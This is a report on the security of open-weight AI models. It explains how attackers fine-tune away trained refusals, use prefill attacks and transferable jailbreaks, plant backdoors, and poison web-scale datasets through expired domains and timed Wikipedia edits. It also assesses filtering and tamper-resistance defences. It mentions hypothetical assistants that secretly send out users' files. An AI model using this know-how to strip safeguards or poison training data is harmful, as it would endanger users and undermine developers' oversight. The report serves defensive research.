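# The security of open-weight and partly open generative models: tampering, data poisoning and data contamination

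## What is released, and who can attack it

A generative model is a computer system that produces text, images or other material after learning patterns from a very large collection of examples. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Their models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, are called closed models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A few of these developers also publish the training data and code.

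Each published part of a model helps people who want to misuse or corrupt it as well as people who want to inspect it. Tampering is a change to a model's weights or internal workings after release, for instance to remove its trained refusals of dangerous requests. In data poisoning, which happens earlier, somebody deliberately places or alters training data to change what the model does. Data contamination is the presence of material that should not be in the training data, such as test questions or unlawful images, whether or not anybody put it there on purpose. What an attacker can attempt and what a defender can notice depend on how the developer built the model and how much of it the developer released.

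### From raw text to a released model

Developers begin by collecting a corpus, the text or images on which they will train the model. The corpus for a large text model contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them copied automatically from public websites. Image models learn from captioned pictures, which developers gather in much the same way. Anybody can post to many of these sites, so strangers contribute to the corpus before the developer does anything with it.

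Developers then filter the data. Software removes duplicate pages, blocks sites full of pornography or abuse, and tries to remove questions from the tests that will later grade the model, a step called decontamination. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the blocking of risky sites as common but not standardised. It explains that filters make mistakes because the web is in hundreds of languages and the same passage can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. It adds that developers may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, when they may have to start again.

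Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this across the whole corpus teaches the model grammar, facts and skills, including any dangerous ones that the filters let through. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that removing it later is difficult. Many developers then add a shorter stage, called midtraining, on concentrated material such as code, mathematics or very long documents.

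A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably follow instructions and has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers teach it both behaviours in post-training. They train the model on sample requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. They then have people rate the model's outputs and train it towards those the raters preferred. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that such ratings can be inconsistent or systematically wrong. Post-training may also include reinforcement learning on practice tasks, in which a program or another model scores the model's attempts and training reinforces those that score well.

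The developer then decides how to release the model. Customers send requests to a closed model through an interface, so the provider can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and cut off customers who break the rules. These safeguards sit outside the weights, unlike refusals, which are trained into them. To release an open-weight model, the developer usually uploads it to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download models and datasets. The developer may include a filter, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch it off. Copies also multiply quickly. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

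### Weights, data and pipeline

"Open" is a loose term in this field. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich review of the security literature, divides openness into three parts, which a developer can publish in any combination.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, examine its internals and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset.

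Open data means that the developer publishes the data used in every stage of training, from pretraining web text to post-training ratings. If another model wrote some of that data, the release should include the text and an explanation of how it was generated. Zingg and colleagues count a partial release as open data if it covers a large portion of the whole, but they reject the looser standard used in some definitions of open-source AI.

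An open pipeline includes everything else a reader would need to understand how the model was made. At a minimum, this means the code for processing the data and for training, testing and serving the model, along with documentation. Some developers also release their settings, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), but there is no consensus on how much of this the label requires. In this report, a fully open model is one with all three parts open.

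The table shows the combinations as Zingg and colleagues found them in October 2026.

| Weights | Data | Pipeline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | OpenAI's GPT-5 family; Anthropic's Claude |
| Closed | One or both open | One or both open | No notable example |
| Open | Closed | Closed | DeepSeek V4; Meta's Llama 4 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zyphra's Zamba2; SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
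| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2; Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland); Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with some data withheld |

Most of the well-known models belong in the third row. Zingg and colleagues report that most models whose developers claim transparency are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. Outside those sixteen, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium in the introduction for releasing weights, data and training code together. But nobody outside the developer can read the training data of the models people usually mean by "open AI models".

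Even the models in the last row may not come with all their training data. Nvidia withholds part of the Nemotron 3 data because it has no right to redistribute it. A fully open model can also depend on a closed one. Language models wrote most of the answers in Nemotron's post-training data for mathematics and coding, and Apertus was trained in part on model-written answers that another model had helped to score. A reader of the published data can see those answers but may be unable to examine the model that wrote them.

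Some open data is only a list of web addresses. Developers publish such lists because the law may not let them republish the text itself, or because the files are too large to host. Zingg and colleagues call this a weaker form of release, but still count it as open if the list is precise enough for somebody to rebuild most of the collection. Pages vanish and licences change, though, and the books portion of RedPajama, an open text corpus, later became unavailable. These lists also create a security risk, because whoever controls an address can change what is there after the developer has compiled the list. A person who downloads the "same" dataset a year later may get different content.

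Several providers of closed models sell fine-tuning services, which do not fit the table. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the ordinary interface. This lets an outsider change the copy's weights even though they never leave the provider's servers. Casper and colleagues observe that the case against open weights rests partly on studies showing that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards, and that several of these studies ran their attacks through such services. A closed model with a fine-tuning service is therefore partly open to tampering, though not to inspection. Unlike a publisher of open weights, the provider can screen the uploaded examples and shut down the altered copy.

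### Four attackers

Zingg and colleagues sort the people who might attack a model by where they stand in relation to its development.

The malicious user has no access to the development process and attacks the finished model. One method is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce something it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. The other is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that another person's model will read. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a shop that plants text on a product page so that automated shopping assistants buy the more expensive item. They define the malicious user as someone who influences the model only through its inputs. This definition fits closed models better than open ones, because a malicious user who has downloaded the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away.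 Their review treats that attack under the same heading.

An outside poisoner might post text on forums, code repositories or websites that developers often copy, without knowing whether or when a developer will collect it. Such an attacker can hope to control only a small fraction of any corpus. A more direct method is to corrupt a published model's weights and offer the result on a site that imitates the real download page.

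The insider works for an honest organisation and has legitimate access to some of its data, code or weights. An engineer might add post-training examples that make the model more likely to write code with security holes. The insider has to get past colleagues who review code and audit data, and past the organisation's tests of the model before release.

When the developer is dishonest, the organisation itself is the attacker, and no internal control stops it. It wants a model that passes outside audits but works against its users, such as an assistant that secretly sends their files to the company.

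In real supply chains, these roles overlap. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, and that any one participant can introduce harmful behaviour. The Bulgarian model BgGPT, for instance, is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 2. Its makers are outsiders to Google but act as the developer for Bulgarian users, who have to trust both them and Google.

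The next table sorts the findings of Zingg and colleagues by attacker. "Helps" means that publishing the part makes the attack easier than it would be against a closed model.

| Published part | Malicious user | Outside poisoner | Insider | Dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Helps: stronger jailbreaks, removable refusals | Helps: can corrupt a copy and pass it off as the original | Little effect | Hinders a little: cannot secretly swap a model that users run themselves |
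| Data | May help: shows which languages the training covered thinly | Helps where the data is a list of addresses | Hinders a little: outsiders can search the data | Hinders a little: outsiders can search the data |
| Pipeline | May help: shows how the guardrails work | Helps: shows which filters the poison must pass | Hinders: outsiders can check how the code selects and orders data | Hinders, if the developer really used the published code |

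The evidence is strongest for the top left cell. Someone who holds the weights can calculate how small changes in the input shift the output and use this to search for a jailbreak. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which such attacks outperformed the best methods that work without access to the weights. Some of these jailbreaks also worked on other models, occasionally on unrelated ones, so an open release can make closed models a little less safe too.

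The argument for the entry on languages is less direct. Several studies have found that jailbreaks succeed more often in languages that were rare in the training data, probably because the model has learned enough of the language to answer but not enough to recognise a harmful request. An attacker could identify those languages from published training data. Zingg and colleagues say only that this could save the attacker effort, and an attacker could also find them by trying a few dozen languages, so the advantage is probably small.

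Publication gives an insider few new means of attack, because the insider has already seen much of the material. It does increase the number of people who might catch the attack afterwards. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can find poison in trillions of tokens, and Zingg and colleagues judge that open data and open weights do not meaningfully help to detect a poisoned model at present. They think publishing the pipeline helps somewhat more, because people can read code. However, a dishonest developer could publish clean code and data but train on something else, and outsiders cannot currently rule this out by repeating the training of a large model.

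Openness also helps defenders. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from experiments on open-weight models, and developers of closed models have used the results. Zingg and colleagues nevertheless think that, for jailbreaks, openness helps attackers more than defenders, because repairing a model is expensive and attackers can keep using the unrepaired copy. Their paper is a review with no new experiments, and it calls for measurements of how much risk each published part adds. Without those measurements, the table shows the direction of each effect but not its size.

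### Poisoning, contamination and backdoors

A dataset is contaminated if it contains material that should not be there, and poisoned if someone put that material there deliberately.

An attacker can poison a model by posting pages online that a developer's software copies into the training corpus, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase comes up. The attacker may not need many pages, since Bengio and colleagues cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough. A corpus can also be contaminated without an attack. If teachers and students discuss the questions and answers of a well-known mathematics test on public websites, and the software copies those pages too, the model's score on that test will be misleading because it has already seen some of the answers.

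Data poisoning and data contamination overlap, since a developer can put test questions into the training data on purpose to improve a score. But poisoning can also occur without contamination. Zingg and colleagues describe attacks that manipulate only the selection of the training data or the order in which the model receives it. Every document in such a corpus may be ordinary, in which case a search for bad documents would find nothing.

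Intent is hard to establish. If a researcher finds malicious text in a published corpus, the developer can reply that the text was already on the web when the company collected it, and this may well be true.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor unless a tester includes the trigger by chance. Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning data or by editing the weights directly. Not all poisoning involves a trigger. The insider's careless-coding model, for example, could write insecure code slightly more often than it otherwise would, for all users and at all times.

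### How many people use open-weight models, and how far behind they are

Open-weight models are widely used. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies, were open-weight. That figure leaves out everyone who goes straight to a provider, so it is a poor measure of the whole market. Mozilla's survey of software developers is a better guide. It found that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Altered versions are also common. By December 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than three million public models, over 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's autumn report.

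Estimates of the capability gap depend on what one measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index from January 2026. The gap is wider in computer security, where misuse is a particular worry. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in that field in October 2026, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the newest strong release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December.

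These numbers may understate the gap between open and closed models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect. The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that tighter American export controls and new obstacles to copying from closed models could leave Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models, as much as nine months behind.

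## Changing the published weights: lost safeguards and attempts to make them last

People who download an open-weight model run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot apply the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a closed model. The developer also cannot recall the file. The only safeguards left are in the model's weights. The model can refuse to give dangerous information, or it can lack the information. Both safeguards can fail, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. Researchers therefore measure a safeguard by how much fine-tuning it withstands, counted in tokens of training text or in steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text.

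### Removing trained refusals

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning brings those abilities back. An attacker therefore only has to train the model to stop refusing, without teaching it any biology or chemistry.

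Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a nearly finished copy to comply with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy then refused almost none of them and still did as well as before on difficult science questions. OpenAI has more expertise and hardware than most attackers, but Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers removed a model's refusals at low cost.

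Fine-tuning can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. O'Brien et al. and Casper et al. both cite experiments in which training on harmless material weakened a model's safeguards. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents may therefore make it less cautious.

Some attacks do not change the weights. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 ways of writing the start of a model's answer for it on 50 open-weight models. They obtained harmful responses from every model, often with success rates above 95 per cent.

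Most people who want a model without refusals can use one that already exists. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found some built for malicious tasks. The number of such models does not measure the harm they do. Some users may want an uncensored model to write violent fiction, and making a weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions.

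The evidence of harm is much clearer for images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The images themselves are illegal, so an offender needs no further skill or equipment once the model works.

### Attacks that carry over to closed models

Attackers can see only a closed model's answers, so they cannot use its weights to search for a jailbreak. They can instead search on an open-weight model and send the input they find to the closed one.

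This works if the two models react to the input in the same way. They may well, because developers train their models on much of the same web text and teach refusals by similar methods.

The successful cases that Zingg and colleagues cite show that attacks can transfer, but not how often they do. A rate measured in a laboratory would also be hard to apply to a commercial service, because the provider can filter the input, close the attacker's account or retrain the model. Transfer is a real risk of publishing weights, but this evidence can't quantify it.

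### Filtering dangerous subjects out of pretraining data

Refusal training does not remove a model's dangerous knowledge, so some researchers have tried to prevent the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues, of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. The models differed in how much text on dangerous biology the team had removed from their training data.

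The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which takes little computation because it only matches words. The team compiled the list by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, go straight into the training data.

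A word search cannot distinguish a dangerous paper from a hospital leaflet that mentions pathogens. The second stage therefore passes the suspicious documents to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including dangerous biology, ordinary biology and general text. The program discards any document that scores above a set threshold.

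The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 specialised processors, so a developer with the resources to train a model can also run this filter. The larger drawback is the loss of text. The strictest version left out the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

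O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46 per cent, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, the team never showed the models the choices together and instead measured the probability each model assigned to each answer. Filtered models scored no better than chance on this version and somewhat better than chance on the multiple-choice version. Their performance on other subjects did not noticeably suffer.

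The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also soon disabled the added safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology.

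Whether this is enough depends on what limits an attacker. Computing power is not the limit, since the whole attack took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that good training text may be harder to obtain. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the filtering study, say it is unclear whether a shortage of data would hold attackers back. The argument is weakest against a state or a large criminal group, which could hire biologists to write the text.

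### Filtering single words

O'Brien and colleagues discard a whole document even if only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read these tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in the other, a blank marker replaced them.

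For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering documents. Both methods had more effect on larger models. With the medical tokens blanked out, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical examinations, and they answered health questions from the public correctly about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model.

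Rathi and Radford also tested the concern that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, their token-filtered models were better at refusing medical questions than an unfiltered model.

The figure of 7,000 describes how much the model failed to learn, not how hard it is to teach the model afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that difficulty for models of up to about a billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on medical articles until they could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and about twice as many, 0.23 million, after token filtering.

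These numbers are also tiny compared with the 305 million tokens in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two tests measure different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, whereas it needs particular facts to answer expert questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller. Still, the comparison shows that the same type of defence can look strong or weak depending on what the tester counts as recovery.

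Filtering also works on protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can help design new ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with between 35 million and 3 billion weights, trained on data that contained no viral proteins. It found that filtering made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and that the effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

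### The limits of filtering

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered them well when the summary was in the prompt. An attacker could therefore supply the missing information by connecting such a model to a search engine or pasting in a textbook chapter.

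O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text could also read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues offer a possible reason to expect more from filtering. Human experts are better than novices at finding specialist information online, and models trained on a specialist subject may likewise be better at finding information about it. If so, a model trained on filtered data would be a worse assistant, even with a search engine, than one trained on unfiltered data. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

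The results from gpt-oss are the hardest to reconcile with the case for filtering. OpenAI reused a filter for weapons-related material from its earlier model GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test the effect of this cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They gave both models the same training to stop them refusing requests. The two models did about equally well on the biology tests, and the researchers concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

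This result is stronger evidence against partial filtering than against filtering in general, because OpenAI left half of the text in those datasets, and a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything relevant. The comparison behind this result also involved two separate models, so other differences between them could have hidden a small effect. Casper and colleagues infer that the result of filtering depends on how developers do it, and complain that model documentation often omits how much data a developer removed.

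Filtering training data has worked for broad technical fields, but not for attitudes such as a willingness to insult people or to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and found that they did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Other experiments have even found that removing harmful text sometimes makes a model easier to manipulate after safety training.

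O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model cannot easily reconstruct technical facts if it has not read the small part of the corpus that contains them, because such facts are precise. Being rude or compliant requires no special facts, so a model can learn these behaviours from many ordinary texts. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

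Casper and colleagues say that very narrow scientific topics are harder to filter out of training data than whole fields. They also leave open whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, which would defeat any filter that checks documents one at a time. Filtering is difficult in computer security too, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Removing everything useful for breaking into computers might leave the model unable to help protect them.

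*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others. It is hard to find another defence that also survives fine-tuning.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains a small set of extra weights to keep the model's internal signals unchanged for harmless text but push them in an unrelated direction for dangerous text, so that the model can no longer process the dangerous subject properly. Another method, RMU, steers the signals for dangerous text towards a random pattern.

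Tamper-resistant training goes further by preparing the model for an attack. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. In general form, the developer looks for weights θ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

L_keep(θ) − λ × average over attacks a of L_harm(a(θ))

L_keep is the model's error on ordinary tasks, which should be low. The term a(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and L_harm is the attacked model's error on dangerous tasks, which should be high. The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance.

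The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulated. A real attacker can use different data, a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or a different fine-tuning method. Casper and colleagues observe that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and that defences that hold against some attacks have failed against others.

Outside testers have found these defences much weaker than their inventors did. Research papers often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other groups tested them. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning. Methods that lasted longer tended to reduce the model's fluency and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues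 left out TAR, a prominent defence, because it was delicate and needed a lot of computing power, and because earlier tests had found that it was easily undone and made models less capable.

They did test circuit breaking, and found that it could make up for a weakness of filtering by helping models resist answering questions on dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two also gave better protection against several other attacks. But every combination of defences failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and put the answer in the prompt, which an attacker who holds the weights can easily do.

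O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about dangerous biology. They had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often increased the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The false documents may have helped the models guess by familiarising them with the subject's vocabulary.

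Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper resistance might be stronger if developers built it in during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tried a simple version of this. They first removed documents from the corpus, starting with the most medical, until they had cut 20 per cent of its tokens. They then trained the model on the remaining text in the normal way, but after every 50 steps they took one step on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, in the opposite direction. Leaving aside some technical adjustments, the two kinds of step are:

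normal step: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ; medical text)

Here ℓ is the model's error in predicting the next token, and ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest. The number η sets the size of a normal step. A normal step moves the weights against this direction to reduce the error, while a suppression step moves them along it, which makes the model worse at medical text. The factor c multiplies the size of the suppression step by five in most of the experiments and by three for the largest model.

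The next table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed during hostile fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
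| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU, which Glarou and Jaggi applied after pretraining, added little protection at any model size. Suppression during pretraining had more effect on larger models, and on the largest the attack took about twenty times as long as it did with filtering alone. Suppression hardly changed performance on general text, though it hurt performance on biology slightly more than document filtering did.

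The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The largest model was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and by this measure an attacker could undo the suppression with about one ten-thousandth of that amount. On medical questions, the suppressed model kept an advantage over document filtering until the end of a longer attack, but by then it was no better than a token-filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi ran the attacks themselves, and earlier methods also looked strong until other groups tested them. The trend with size is the most promising part of the result, but somebody would need to confirm it on much larger models and on a dangerous subject.

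### Worst-case tests before release

A developer that cannot prevent hostile fine-tuning can at least try it on the model before publishing the weights. Ordinary safety tests measure how often the released model refuses, which is weak evidence of what it could do after an attacker had altered it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for assessments of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning.

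Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with good technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They trained one copy of the model on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on computer security, using 264 puzzles of the kind set in hacking competitions.

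They judged the copies against two standards. The first was OpenAI's "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. They used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below this level, as a practical reference point. The second standard was the capability of models people could already download, since a new model adds little danger if equally capable ones are freely available.

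Hostile training substantially improved the model's biology scores, both because the model stopped refusing and because it became more capable. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored slightly higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

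The security training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. Removing refusals helped the attackers little because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as using its time poorly and giving up too early. Repeated attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

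OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed these tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

The test was more demanding than a count of refusals, but it could not establish an upper limit on what attackers might do. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and used simple tools. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, though they thought doing so might have raised the scores further. These limitations may make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models either, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those already were, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome and made the release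 decision itself.

Wallace and colleagues recognise that if a model is compared only with what is already available, every developer could release one slightly more dangerous than the last, and each release would pass the test while the total danger kept rising. They therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace, so a result for one model in August 2025 is weak evidence that its successors will be safe.

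Few developers have published such tests. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a hostile fine-tuning test before release. They also found no standard procedure for these tests. Most research concentrates on fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by deleting some of a model's weights, merging it with another model or storing its weights at lower precision. Access to the weights also allows them to add a backdoor.

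## How poisoned text reaches a training corpus

An attacker can also corrupt a model before it is trained, by poisoning the data it will learn from. Posting hostile text or pictures on a public website is easy, but getting them into a finished corpus is harder. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, has to visit the right page. Other software then has to extract the attacker's text without filtering it out.

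Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data and asked what damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a well-known dataset. They found two ways, one for datasets that are lists of web addresses and one for datasets copied from Wikipedia.

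### Web addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, with a caption for each picture. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Whoever controls a listed address decides what later users download from it.

Website owners rent their domain names for limited periods. If an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. An attacker who does this cannot change the caption, because it is part of the published list.

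Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the pictures were on expired domains. Older datasets were generally more exposed. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for $1,000.

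The researchers bought some of the expired domains and recorded who asked for the missing pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They left those downloads unpoisoned and tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures and training a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The model mislabelled a picture of their choice in 60 per cent of trials, although the replacements made up only 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The model recognises pictures rather than generating them, so the result is only indirect evidence about image generators.

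Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of every picture along with its address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The download program can then discard any picture whose hash does not match the published one. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

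The hash check stops this attack, but it also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or compress their images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design pictures to evade it. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

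### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its site, called snapshots, for developers to use, and does not allow them to crawl the live site. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, it made these snapshots twice a month, on known dates. Its software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a particular article.

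An attacker could therefore insert false text shortly before the software copied the article. Volunteers might soon remove the text, but it would stay in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues compared their predictions with 18 months of Wikipedia's editing history and estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they doubted anybody would reach this figure in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

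Smaller Wikipedia editions were often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the most vulnerable had an estimated rate of 25.3 per cent. Copying a small edition takes less time, which makes its timing easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

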